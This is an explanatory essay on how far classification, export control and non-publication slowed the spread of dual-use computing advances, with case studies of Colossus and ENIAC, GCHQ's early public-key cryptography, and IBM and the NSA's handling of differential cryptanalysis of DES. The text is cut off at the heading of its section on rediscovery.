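# How well secrecy has slowed the spread of dual-use computing breakthroughs

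## What secrecy can delay, and how delay is measured

Much of computing is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian uses and military, intelligence or criminal ones. The first large electronic computers broke ciphers and calculated the paths of artillery shells, and the same encryption protects purchases and spies' messages. Since the Second World War, governments and companies have tried to keep certain computing advances from their rivals by classifying them, restricting exports or declining to publish. Most of the advances that historians can study eventually spread, but the cases differ in how long that took and how much of the delay secrecy caused.

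*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate within the two companies over whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only in-house. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. How much a company can gain by holding a model back depends heavily on how soon somebody else will have one as good.

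### What can be kept secret, and how

A secret about a technology can cover four things, and they leak at very different speeds.

The smallest piece of information a rival can learn is that something can be done. A rival who learns this knows that money spent on the problem will not be wasted. The Soviet engineer Bashir Rameev is said to have taken up computers in 1947 after hearing on BBC radio that the Americans had built one. Inventing Europe's *Computer secrets leaked via the... radio?* tells the story as fact, while *75 Years of Information Technology in Russia*, on the engineering-history wiki ETHW, calls it a legend. The story is plausible either way, since an able engineer may be able to start without circuit diagrams, which a news bulletin would not contain.

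*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examined how AI developers might protect their methods. Methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some can be described in a few sentences. The attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer design used in most large language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can also infer some methods from a product's behaviour. Anyone who used a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, could see the idea behind it, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

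A developer can also keep the finished artefact secret. For software this is the code, and for an AI model it is the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Unlike an idea, weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but anyone who copies them can run the model without doing any of the research. The RAND researchers add that a stolen method can be worth more than stolen weights in the long run, because the thief can apply it to successive generations of models.

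The last category is equipment and skill, meaning the machines needed to build a technology and the tacit knowledge that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Both spread slowly even without secrecy. A stolen training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

The three approaches to secrecy restrict different things. Classification is a state's legal restriction of information to people it has cleared. It can hide everything about a technology, including its existence, but it binds only people within that state's reach, so a foreigner who has the same idea is free to publish it. Export control is a rule that goods, software or technical data may not leave a country without a licence. It seldom hides the existence of a technology and mainly restricts artefacts and equipment. Withholding publication is a choice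 by researchers or firms not to release a method, code or model. Firms that do this often still announce the result to attract customers, which reveals that it can be done but keeps the details secret.

### Lag and delay

The observed lag is the time between the first holder having a technology and a second party having it. It is easy to measure, at least once the archives open, because both dates are historical facts. Delay is how much later others got the technology than they would have without the secrecy. It is harder to measure because nobody observes when they would have got it otherwise.

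The observed lag usually overstates the delay caused by secrecy. Suppose a laboratory has a technique in 2010 and a rival has it five years later, in 2015. If the laboratory had published everything in 2010, the rival would still have had to buy equipment, train staff and make its own mistakes. If that would have taken three years, the rival would have had the technique in 2013, so secrecy delayed it by two years. In general, the lag equals the delay plus the time the second party would have needed anyway. The lag and the delay are equal only when the second party could have used the technique as soon as it was published, which is rare for anything that takes skill to build.

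Measuring the delay requires a date that has to be inferred, which is when rivals would have had the method if it had been public. The best evidence is usually what they were already doing when the secrecy began, since a team that was halfway there would have lost little time by not being told. It also helps to know how quickly people moved in similar cases where the method was public.

Comparing a cipher with a chip factory requires the same figures for both. The first three are the dates when the first holder had the technology, when a second party had it, and when it was widely available, meaning that anyone with ordinary competence and money could buy it or build it from public sources. The others are low, central and high estimates of how many years secrecy delayed the technology's spread, each given with the assumption behind it. The central estimate is a judgement. The low estimate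 is normally based on the assumption that rivals would have got the technology at about the same time without secrecy. The high estimate is normally based on the assumption that openness would have given it to them immediately, so the observed lag is a natural ceiling on the delay for the second party.

### A simple model of independent rediscovery

A secret can end through a leak, theft, deliberate release or independent rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same thing without access to the first party's work.

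Suppose n teams that don't know the secret are capable of finding the result, and each has a chance r of finding it in any given year. If the teams work independently and r stays constant, the group makes discoveries at a rate of nr per year, so the expected wait for the first one is about 1/(nr) years. At r = 5%, the expected wait is 10 years with 2 teams and 1 year with 20.

These are averages, and actual times vary widely around them. The chance that the secret survives t years is e^(−nrt). With 2 teams, there is about a 10% chance that somebody finds the result in the first year and a 14% chance that nobody has found it after twenty. With 20 teams, the secret has only a 5% chance of lasting three years. A long-lived secret is therefore weak evidence of good security, since it may have lasted only because few people were looking.

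The model also shows why even the fact that something is feasible is worth hiding. If news that it works draws eighteen more teams into the search, the expected wait falls from ten years to one, even if nobody leaks any of the method. The news probably raises r as well, since teams stop wasting effort on the possibility that the problem has no solution.

Neither assumption holds very well. Teams read the same journals and buy the same components, so r tends to stay near zero for everyone until some missing ingredient appears, then rise for everyone together. Alan Turing devised an important statistical method in classified wartime work. Abraham Wald rediscovered it, developed it further and called it sequential analysis, according to the computer scientist Randell in *The COLOSSUS* (1980). *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) cites earlier work on such coincidences, including Robert Merton's 1961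 paper on multiple discoveries and a 1978 paper by Dean Simonton on how well they fit the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), however, finds no systematic treatment of the subject in mathematics, and mentions a Poisson model of discovery that its proposer offered tongue-in-cheek. So 1/(nr) is useful for estimating a delay's order of magnitude and whether a change would lengthen or shorten it, but not for forecasting a date.

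The RAND researchers use "shelf life" for AI methods to cover both the time until another party finds the same insight and the time until something better replaces it. They put it at anything from weeks to years. Replacement can be as damaging to a secret as rediscovery. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, so a competitor may match a secret model by another route without learning how the original worked. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly argues that proprietary methods kept inside a leading company could considerably slow developers with small budgets in catching up, but that these developers still catch up in the long run, provided that shared progress does not stop altogether.

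### Colossus and ENIAC

Colossus, the British codebreaking computer, shows how far apart the life of a secret and the delay it causes can be.

During the war, codebreakers at Bletchley Park attacked the Lorenz cipher, which protected German teleprinter messages, partly by running long loops of punched paper tape past a reader and counting coincidences. An early machine, Heath Robinson, needed two loops to run exactly in step, and the tapes shrank, wore and broke. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office's research station, proposed generating one of the two streams electronically inside the machine. That would take about 1,500 valves (vacuum tubes), which as far as Randell could establish was well beyond anything yet tried in Britain or the United States. Many people doubted that so many valves could work together. Flowers had practical, tacit knowledge from telephone exchanges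 that valves mostly fail at or just after switching on, so he expected a machine that was never switched off to be reliable. Bletchley would not back the project officially, so the director of the research station authorised it, and Flowers's team built the machine, Colossus, in eleven months. Randell dates the first working machine at Bletchley to December 1943, though accounts often place Colossus in 1944, when the improved Mark II arrived.

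Colossus was kept so secret that the technicians who wired its panels could not tell what the circuits were for. According to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*, nearly all the machines were scrapped once they had served their purpose, along with the design documents. When Randell asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to release information in the early 1970s, Heath refused, saying the operation "still has important current implications". A few participants had published guarded hints by then. The first official release, a set of captioned photographs, came on 20 October 1975, almost 32 years after Colossus first ran, but the detailed logical design and the machine's purpose stayed classified.

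None of this did much to hold back electronic computing. At the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert had begun work on ENIAC in May 1943, seven months before Colossus ran, because the US Army wanted it for ballistics calculations. ENIAC had about 18,000 valves, did its first work in late 1945 or early 1946, and was shown to the public on 14 February 1946. Randell found no link between the two projects, but he did find that both used an electronic counting circuit that the physicist W. B. Lewis had developed in Cambridge before the war and described in print. Flowers had to redesign the circuit, while the Americans used it largely unchanged. Vannevar Bush at MIT had also sketched a program-controlled electronic computer in 1937 and 1938. With the basic techniques public and the war supplying money, the chance of success had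 risen for everyone at once.

Colossus did logical operations and counting for one family of codebreaking problems, while ENIAC did arithmetic. Neither stored its program in memory the way later computers do. The two-year gap applies to large programmable electronic machines in general. If "the technology" means methods for breaking the Lorenz cipher, which were what the government cared about, secrecy protected it for far longer.

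American openness, some of it unplanned, spread the computer. ENIAC's unveiling made the front page of the *New York Times* and showed publicly that a machine with thousands of valves could work. Plans for its successor, EDVAC, were already circulating. In June 1945 Herman Goldstine, ENIAC's security officer, had sent out 24 copies of John von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which set out the stored-program design, in which instructions and data share one memory. Copies soon went abroad, and Turing cited the report in his own proposal for a British computer, the ACE. In the summer of 1946 the Moore School taught the EDVAC plans in an eight-week course. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge, who had read the report, attended the course and had his own machine, EDSAC, running in May 1949. Engineers at Manchester had already got a small stored-program prototype working in 1948. The report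 later counted in law as a public disclosure, so EDVAC's designers lost their patent.

Some designers may have managed without the report. The Soviet MESM first ran in November 1950. Communications of the ACM reports the historian Boris Malinovsky's claim that its designer, Sergei Lebedev, worked out the stored-program principle entirely on his own. If so, he rediscovered the method years after newspapers had reported on their front pages that electronic computers were feasible.

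By keeping Colossus secret, Britain lost mostly credit and influence. Flowers and his colleague William Chandler toured American laboratories in September and October 1945 and saw ENIAC, but could say nothing of what they had built. Flowers went back to working on telephone exchanges. The skill still spread through people who had worked on Colossus. Max Newman, who had run the Colossus section, took a chair at Manchester and won a grant for a computing laboratory there, and Chandler helped to build a machine based on an early version of the ACE. Flowers later wrote that when stored-program computers became known, engineers with his background "were able to go right ahead with their development".

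If Britain had told the Americans everything in December 1943, they might have had an electronic computer half a year sooner, though that figure is a guess and probably generous. ENIAC was already under way, and most of the remaining work was building and testing a very large machine. Proof that 1,500 valves could run reliably might have let its builders proceed less cautiously.

| Large programmable electronic computers | |
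|---|---|
| First holder had it | December 1943 (Britain) |
| A second party had it | Late 1945 or early 1946 (United States) |
| Widely available | From 1946 as public know-how; 1951 as a machine to buy |
| Delay, low | 0 years, if news of Colossus would not have sped up the building of ENIAC |
| Delay, central | 0.5 years, if British experience with valves would have shortened design and testing |
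| Delay, high | 2 years, if the Americans could have copied Colossus at once |

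## Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, 1969–1997

Between 1969 and 1976, three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas behind the encryption that now protects online payments. GCHQ classified their work. Researchers at Stanford and MIT found the same ideas and published them in 1976 and 1977, but GCHQ did not acknowledge the earlier work until December 1997. The secret was a few pages of mathematics that a competent reader could have grasped in an afternoon, whereas a rival would have needed months to copy Colossus, which was a roomful of equipment.

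### The key-distribution problem

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, a string of letters or digits that set up the cipher. Somebody had to carry the key safely from one to the other. The number of keys grows quickly with the size of the network. If every pair among 1,000 people needs its own key, somebody has to make and deliver 499,500 of them.

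In the late 1960s, British officers foresaw radios so small and cheap that every soldier might have one. Clifford Cocks, one of the three GCHQ inventors, recalled in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that encrypted equipment was spreading to lower levels of the forces. For every device, people still had to deliver the keys by hand, store them carefully and then destroy them. The military asked James Ellis to look into the problem at the beginning of 1969, according to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999). Ellis worked in the part of GCHQ that protected British communications, and had come from the Post Office research station where Tommy Flowers built Colossus.

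Ellis proposed a system that needs no shared secret. Singh explains it with padlocks in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. Bob leaves a supply of open padlocks at post offices around the world and keeps the only key at home. Alice puts a message in a box, snaps one of Bob's padlocks shut on it and posts the box. Anyone can close a padlock, but only Bob can open it, and he never has to send the key to anyone. The mathematical version needs an operation that is easy to carry out but very hard to reverse without extra information. Bob publishes the instructions for the operation (the public key) and keeps the extra information (the private key) secret. A network of 1,000 people then needs only 1,000 pairs of keys.

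### Ellis's proof, 1970

Everyone in the field, including Ellis, had thought secure communication without a shared key was obviously impossible, because an eavesdropper who heard everything the recipient heard could understand everything the recipient understood. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, a memoir written in 1987, Ellis credited a 1944 Bell Telephone report on secure telephone speech with changing his mind. In the Bell scheme, the recipient plays noise onto the line while the other person talks. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the recipient knows the noise and can subtract it. The scheme was impractical, but it worked without a shared key because the recipient took part in the encryption.

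Ellis then asked whether ordinary digital messages could have the same property, and found a proof within minutes, in bed one night. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, his secret report of January 1970, sets out the proof using three enormous look-up tables, all of which the enemy may own. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x. The sender looks up x and the message together in the second table and sends back the entry found there. The recipient then looks up that entry and k together in the third table and reads off the message. An eavesdropper has x but not k. Because the tables list their entries in random order, the eavesdropper can only work backwards by searching, which with 100-bit numbers means checking up to 2^100 entries, or about 10^30.

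Nobody could ever build such tables. Ellis claimed only that a solution could exist, and that someone might find a practical process that behaved like the tables. According to Singh, GCHQ's experts agreed with Ellis's reasoning, but for more than three years none of them found such a process.

### Cocks's method with small numbers

Cocks had studied number theory, the mathematics of whole numbers, before he joined GCHQ in September 1973. About six weeks after he joined, a colleague, Nick Patterson, mentioned Ellis's idea to him as a curiosity. Cocks told Singh that working out a method took "no more than half an hour". He described the whole method in about a page in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November 1973.

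The recipient picks two prime numbers, say p = 5 and q = 7, and multiplies them to get n = 35. (Neither prime may divide the other minus one.) The recipient announces n openly and keeps p and q secret. To send the message 2, the sender raises it to the power n and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, which mathematicians write as "mod n":

2^35 mod 35 = 18

The sender transmits 18. To read it, the recipient first works out two exponents from the secret primes. One is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by p and divided by q − 1. Here it is 5, because 5 × 5 = 25, which is one more than a multiple of 6. The other does the same job with p and q exchanged, and is 3, because 7 × 3 = 21, one more than a multiple of 4. Then:

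18^3 mod 5 = 2 and 18^5 mod 7 = 2

The only number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2 itself, so that was the message.

The method works because of a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If q is prime, raising a number to the power q does not change its remainder mod q, so the remainders of its successive powers repeat every q − 1 steps. With q = 7, they repeat every 6 steps. The sender raised the message to the power 35, which is 5 × 7. Mod 7, the factor of 7 has no effect, so this is the same as raising the message to the power 5. The recipient raises the result to the power 5 again, which makes the total power 25. Since 25 is one more than a multiple of 6, this recovers the original message.

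An eavesdropper sees 35 and 18 and needs the factors of 35. These are easy to find, but factoring becomes much harder as n grows. Cocks estimated the eavesdropper's work at roughly the fourth root of n, while the work for sender and recipient grows only as the square or cube of the number of digits. For a 100-digit n, the eavesdropper needs about 10^25 steps, and the sender and recipient need at most a few million.

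RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised at MIT in 1977, is the general form of this scheme. The recipient can choose almost any encryption exponent e and publishes it along with n. The decryption exponent d is a number for which ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Cocks's scheme is the special case e = n. In the example, (p − 1)(q − 1) = 24 and d = 11, since 35 × 11 = 385 = 16 × 24 + 1, and 18^11 mod 35 gives 2 in a single step. With a small e, only the recipient needs to do heavy computing. The two exponents are also interchangeable, so the recipient can sign a document by applying d to it, and anyone can check the signature with e. Ellis called the differences between the two methods superficial and pointed out that Cocks's way of decrypting, with the two primes separately, takes less computation. Users of RSA later adopted the same shortcut.

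### Williamson's key exchange

Early in 1974 Cocks described the scheme to Malcolm Williamson, a school friend who had also joined GCHQ. Williamson didn't believe it and took the problem home, against the rules. He spent five hours looking for a flaw and found another solution instead.

*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 21 January 1974) describes a version in which a message passes between sender and recipient three times. The method is like posting a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second padlock and returns it, the sender removes the first padlock and posts it again, and the recipient removes the second. The padlocks represent secret exponents, which the two sides can apply and remove in any order.

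Williamson later found a simpler scheme, in which the two sides create a shared key and then use it in an ordinary cipher. Both know a base and a modulus, say 2 and 11, which need not be secret. One side picks the secret number 3 and sends 2^3 mod 11 = 8. The other picks 4 and sends 2^4 mod 11 = 5. The first computes 5^3 mod 11 and the second 8^4 mod 11, and both get 4. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 5 would have to work out which powers of 2 they are mod 11, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large. The earliest surviving write-up is Williamson's *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August 1976, although Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of the scheme much earlier.

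### The academics catch up

In June 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford presented the concept of public-key cryptography at the National Computer Conference in New York. They did not yet have a working method. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), Ellis wrote a classified paper on their work in July and judged that they had little idea how to find a method. About a month later they had worked out the same key exchange as Williamson, and they published it in November in *New Directions in Cryptography*. By then, an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, had filed a memorandum with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

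Rivest, Shamir and Adleman issued their scheme as an MIT technical memo on 4 April 1977. *Scientific American* described it that August, and 7,000 readers requested the full report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Stanford Magazine*. In July 1977, after both methods had been published, an NSA employee warned in a letter that such papers might break arms-export law.

| | Written down at GCHQ | Published by academics | Lag |
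|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA-type scheme | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange, counted from Williamson's three-pass version | 21 January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Key exchange, in the form Diffie and Hellman found | 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The two figures for the key exchange are limits on the true lag, which depends on when Williamson thought of the simpler form. According to Singh, he had done so by 1975.

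GCHQ lost most of its lead between the concept and a working scheme. That step took it nearly four years, while academics got from the concept to the key exchange in five months and to RSA in ten. Ellis had to wait until a number theorist joined the agency and happened to hear about the problem, whereas Diffie and Hellman announced theirs publicly and three people at MIT took it up.

These lags depend on GCHQ's own dates, which some historians at first hesitated to accept. Campbell (1999) reported in *Going to war over prime numbers* that the agency had put retyped copies of documents on the web and would not release the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". The evidence has since improved. The Aperiodical reported that GCHQ published two of Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech by its director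 at MIT, and Arenth's memorandum of October 1976 already mentions Williamson's top-secret paper of 1974.

Some have claimed that the NSA invented public-key cryptography before GCHQ did. In a talk described in an article from the Coordinated Science Laboratory, a speaker traced the invention to the NSA and a Kennedy-era memorandum about locks for nuclear weapons. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, also said that the agency had the idea first, but Campbell found that nobody had ever substantiated the claim. If it were true, every lag in the table would be longer.

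### Whether anything leaked

GCHQ had shared the work with its allies, so a hint could have reached an American university through the NSA. In 1999 an Irish cryptographer, Michael Purser, suggested on a mailing list that the MIT group had probably overheard enough to work out the rest. Rivest (1999), in *RSA invention*, replied that the three had used only Diffie and Hellman's paper and other public sources, and had at times been so discouraged that they tried to prove the idea impossible. They would hardly have tried that if they had heard that GCHQ had a working method. Cocks has also dismissed the idea of a leak, and Corrigan-Gibbs found that the NSA, though furious about *New Directions*, accepted that Diffie and Hellman had seen nothing classified.

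The order of discovery also suggests that the academics worked independently. GCHQ found the RSA-type scheme before the key exchange, while the academics found the key exchange first. Ellis also noted that GCHQ had not anticipated another early public method, based on the knapsack problem.

A rumour of the British work later reached Diffie, probably through the NSA, and in September 1982 he drove to Cheltenham to ask Ellis about it. The two accounts of their meeting differ. In Singh's version, Ellis avoided the subject until Diffie was about to leave, then said quietly that "you people did much more with it than we did". In Ellis's classified memo for GCHQ, which Bomgardner quotes, Ellis was asked how he had invented public-key cryptography and replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Ellis had reason to leave the first remark out of a report to his employer. By either account, Diffie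 learned at most that GCHQ had been there first, and by then the methods had been public for five years.

### Why GCHQ neither used it nor released it

The main obstacle to using public-key cryptography was cost. Cocks said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that GCHQ thought hard about building a system and concluded, correctly at the time, that it would be too expensive. It would have needed special hardware and still been very slow, and the aim was to save money. In a 1976 note, Williamson made a rough guess that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, enough to encrypt some 200 characters of text. But he thought that special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph line, and that the method was feasible with the technology of the time.

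Williamson had also "come to doubt the whole theory", because he had no proof that the method was secure. He conceded that nobody had such a proof for ordinary ciphers either, but it still bothered him, and he regretted not knowing enough of the relevant mathematics. Campbell argues that secrecy did real harm here, because a university researcher in the same position could have asked the best specialists in the world.

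Cost and doubt explain why GCHQ didn't build anything, but habit seems to have been reason enough to keep the work secret. Ellis wrote in 1987 that most scientists want to publish first, whereas cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least about it, so agencies normally release a secret only once it has no further use. A patent would have meant publication, and in the early 1970s it was unclear whether anyone could patent an algorithm. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public and block them, but senior managers overruled him. According to LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist, the agency also wanted to hide how closely it worked with the NSA.

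From 1977 GCHQ had little left to protect except the history of its work. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis, told Singh that managers came close to approving a paper in 1984, partly because GCHQ wanted the confidence of customers outside the military. The uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright, then turned the mood against any disclosure. Ellis wrote his history in 1987, and GCHQ filed it away. GCHQ did not mention *Spycatcher* in its own statement, which *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Gutmann, 1997) reproduced. It wrote only that it had decided "on balance" to keep the record internal.

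A conference talk finally led GCHQ to disclose its invention of public-key cryptography. Cocks was due to present some unclassified work on RSA at Cirencester on 18 December 1997, and under the existing policy he would have had to lie if anyone asked whether he had invented it. GCHQ put the history written by Ellis, who had died on 25 November, on the web and let Cocks open his talk with the full story.

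The American cryptographer Schneier (1998) judged the agency more harshly in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, writing that it had found the mathematics but "never understood its significance". He argued that armies hand out keys down a chain of command and soldiers seldom need to write to strangers, so GCHQ saw neither the use for key management nor the possibility of digital signatures. He is wrong about key management, which was the problem Ellis was trying to solve. Ellis's 1970 report names "remote key setting" as a "very profitable use". Schneier's criticism is stronger on signatures, which appear in none of the three men's early papers, and on the wider importance of the idea. Cocks told Chalkdust that hardly anyone outside government used cryptography then, and that "I certainly did not foresee where technology would go in the future!"

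Britain seems to have gained little or nothing from the secrecy. GCHQ had no public-key system in service to protect, so the only possible benefit was that foreign targets went without the method for another three years, while it was still too slow and expensive for almost anyone to use. Britain gave up the patents, and with them some part of a business that sold for $200 million in 1996.

### The delay to public use

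Secrecy delayed public knowledge of the method by nearly the full 3.4-year lag. A mathematician who read Cocks's note in November 1973 would have learned the scheme that day.

Public-key cryptography took years to come into use even after it was published. Campbell interviewed an American designer of systems for monitoring nuclear test bans who read about RSA in *Scientific American* and started work immediately. He had a government budget and an obvious need, and RSA was inside monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan by 1986, about nine years later. The first military telephone to use public keys, the STU-III, also dates from the 1980s. Inman recalled that there was "no demand" for strong encryption outside governments for years after it became available. In its 1997 explanation, GCHQ listed faster processors among the changes since 1987 that had made the method practicable.

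Publication in 1973 would have given people more time to test the mathematics and design special hardware, which might have helped a few well-funded users start sooner. It would not have made chips faster, and ordinary commercial use, which had to wait for cheap processors and the internet, would probably have come in the 1990s regardless. The central estimate of a one-year delay is therefore a guess about the early, specialised users. Counting from Ellis's report would raise the upper limit to 6.4 years, but that report proved only that public-key encryption was possible and did not provide a usable method.

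| Public-key encryption of the RSA type | |
|---|---|
| First holder had it | November 1973 (GCHQ) |
| A second party had it | April 1977 (MIT, by independent rediscovery) |
| Widely available | From 1977 as a published method; 1980s in working equipment |
| Delay to use, low | 0 years, if processor speed and demand set the date of first use |
| Delay to use, central | 1 year, if well-funded users would have built special hardware sooner |
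| Delay to use, high | 3.4 years, if every use would have come earlier by the whole lag |

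## Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA, 1974–1994

While GCHQ was keeping public-key cryptography secret, IBM published a cipher but withheld the reasons for its design. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became an American government standard in 1977 and then the most widely used cipher in the world. Its designers had strengthened it against a codebreaking method that nobody had described publicly. They knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Academics began to rediscover it in 1988 and named it differential cryptanalysis.

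### The cipher

IBM went into encryption because Lloyds Bank in London wanted secure cash machines, according to Konheim's *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*, a history by a former manager of IBM's mathematicians. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that a thief who tapped the line to a cash machine could record the message authorising a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. Coppersmith helped design DES, which grew out of an earlier IBM cipher, Horst Feistel's Lucifer. The NSA advised on the design. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It published IBM's design for comment in March 1975 and issued it as a standard in January 1977.

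DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key. It splits each block into halves and puts them through 16 rounds of scrambling. In each round it mixes one half with some of the key bits, looks up the result in eight substitution tables, or S-boxes, shuffles the output and mixes that into the other half. The halves then swap places. All the mixing uses XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

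Each S-box takes in six bits and outputs four. The S-boxes matter most because the rest of DES is linear, and simple algebra would undo it. The standard printed all eight S-box tables, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the numbers in them.

### How the attack works

The attacker knows everything about the cipher except the key, and can get the target's machine to encrypt chosen messages. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a few chosen bits, and follows only the difference between them through the rounds. The attacker cannot follow a single message this way, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box.

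Suppose the bits arriving at an S-box are a for the first message and b for the second, and the key bits are k. The S-box receives a ⊕ k and b ⊕ k. The difference between these inputs is

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key has cancelled out. The attacker doesn't know either input, but does know exactly how they differ.

The attacker then has to guess the difference between the outputs. For each input difference there are 32 pairs of inputs and 16 conceivable output differences, so in an even table each output difference would come from two pairs. The real tables are uneven. In Coppersmith's example, which uses the first S-box and an input difference of 110100, only eight of the 16 output differences occur, and one of them, 0010, occurs for 8 of the 32 pairs. An attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

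The output differences of one round determine the input differences of the next, so the attacker can work out a likely pattern of differences for the whole cipher. The chance that a pair of messages follows the pattern is roughly the product of the chances at each S-box. The attacker can't see the differences between rounds, but can check whether the two encrypted messages differ as the pattern predicts. The attacker keeps encrypting pairs until some do.

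An attacker can use those pairs to find the key. The encrypted messages reveal the bits that went into the last round, and the pattern supplies the output difference of each S-box there. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) lists which inputs can produce which differences. For the first S-box, an input difference of 110100 and an output difference of 0100 can come only from the inputs 010011 and 100111. If the message bits were 000001 and 110101, only the key bits 010010 or 100110 could turn them into those inputs, so one pair of messages cuts the 64 possible values of these six key bits to two. Over many pairs, the true value keeps recurring while the false ones vary.

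### How the designers blunted it

IBM's designers limited the attacker's chance of predicting how a difference would pass through each S-box, and forced the attacker to make many such predictions. One rule was that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference, no more than 8 could produce the same output difference, so the attacker's chance at any S-box with differing inputs is at most one in four. Other rules made differences spread to more S-boxes. If two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, and the shuffle sends the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes in the next round.

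The best pattern left to an attacker involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, with no differences at all entering the S-boxes in the rounds between. The designers had a special rule to make this pattern unlikely. Its chance in each active round is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234

Biham and Shamir found ways to get past the first and last few rounds, so the pattern has to hold for only 12 of the 16. Six of those rounds are active, and the chance that the pattern holds through all six is (1/234)^6, or about one in 2^47.2. Their attack therefore needs about 160 trillion chosen messages.

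Trying every key would take 2^56 attempts, about 450 times the number of chosen messages the differential attack needs. But an attacker can try keys on any number of computers, whereas the chosen messages have to be encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key. Konheim mentions a DES chip that took 16 microseconds per block, which would have needed about 80 years to encrypt them all. Coppersmith reasonably called the differential attack infeasible, and DES was eventually broken by using faster chips to try keys. Landau (2000), in *Standing the Test of Time*, describes a $250,000 machine that found a key this way in 56 hours in 1998.

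DES's resistance to differential cryptanalysis depended on IBM's particular tables, called S-boxes. Biham and Shamir found that DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break, and that just reordering IBM's eight could reduce the number of chosen messages needed for an attack to about 2^38.

### Why IBM kept quiet

Coppersmith wrote that IBM withheld the design criteria after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers, and so weakened the "competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography. Walter Tuchman, who led the DES project, told Konheim that the NSA cared most about keeping these criteria secret. The government was less successful at hiding the cipher itself. In October 1973 it placed a secrecy order on Feistel's patent application, forbidding him to disclose the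 invention, but he had already published the ideas and the order lasted four weeks.

Accounts differ on how much IBM discovered for itself. Konheim credits IBM's own researchers with discovering the attack. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that a designer said at the September 1976 workshop that IBM had derived its criteria independently, that some coincided with classified ones, and that the team had agreed not to publish them. But according to *Data Encryption Standard*, NIST's short history of the cipher, Tuchman said he changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not known about. IBM also said that sensitive information had emerged while the NSA was testing its algorithms, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

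The NSA's Dickie George went further in 2011, telling a conference, "We had to change the S-boxes" (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). According to Tuchman, whose account Hughes passed on in *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?* (2004), an IBM computer generated candidate S-boxes over a weekend once the requirements were fixed, and the chip designers picked the set that needed the smallest circuit. The NSA may therefore have influenced the requirements without choosing the numbers in the S-boxes.

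If the criteria did match classified ones, IBM had rediscovered an attack the NSA already knew, and the agency kept it secret by asking IBM, the only other holder, to stay silent. Nobody outside the agency has established how long it had known. Farquhar (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, repeats an Australian official's recollection that a well-known American cryptographer had given the date as about 1965, but Farquhar could find no record of the remark. The NSA may therefore have had the attack well before 1974.

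### Rediscovery

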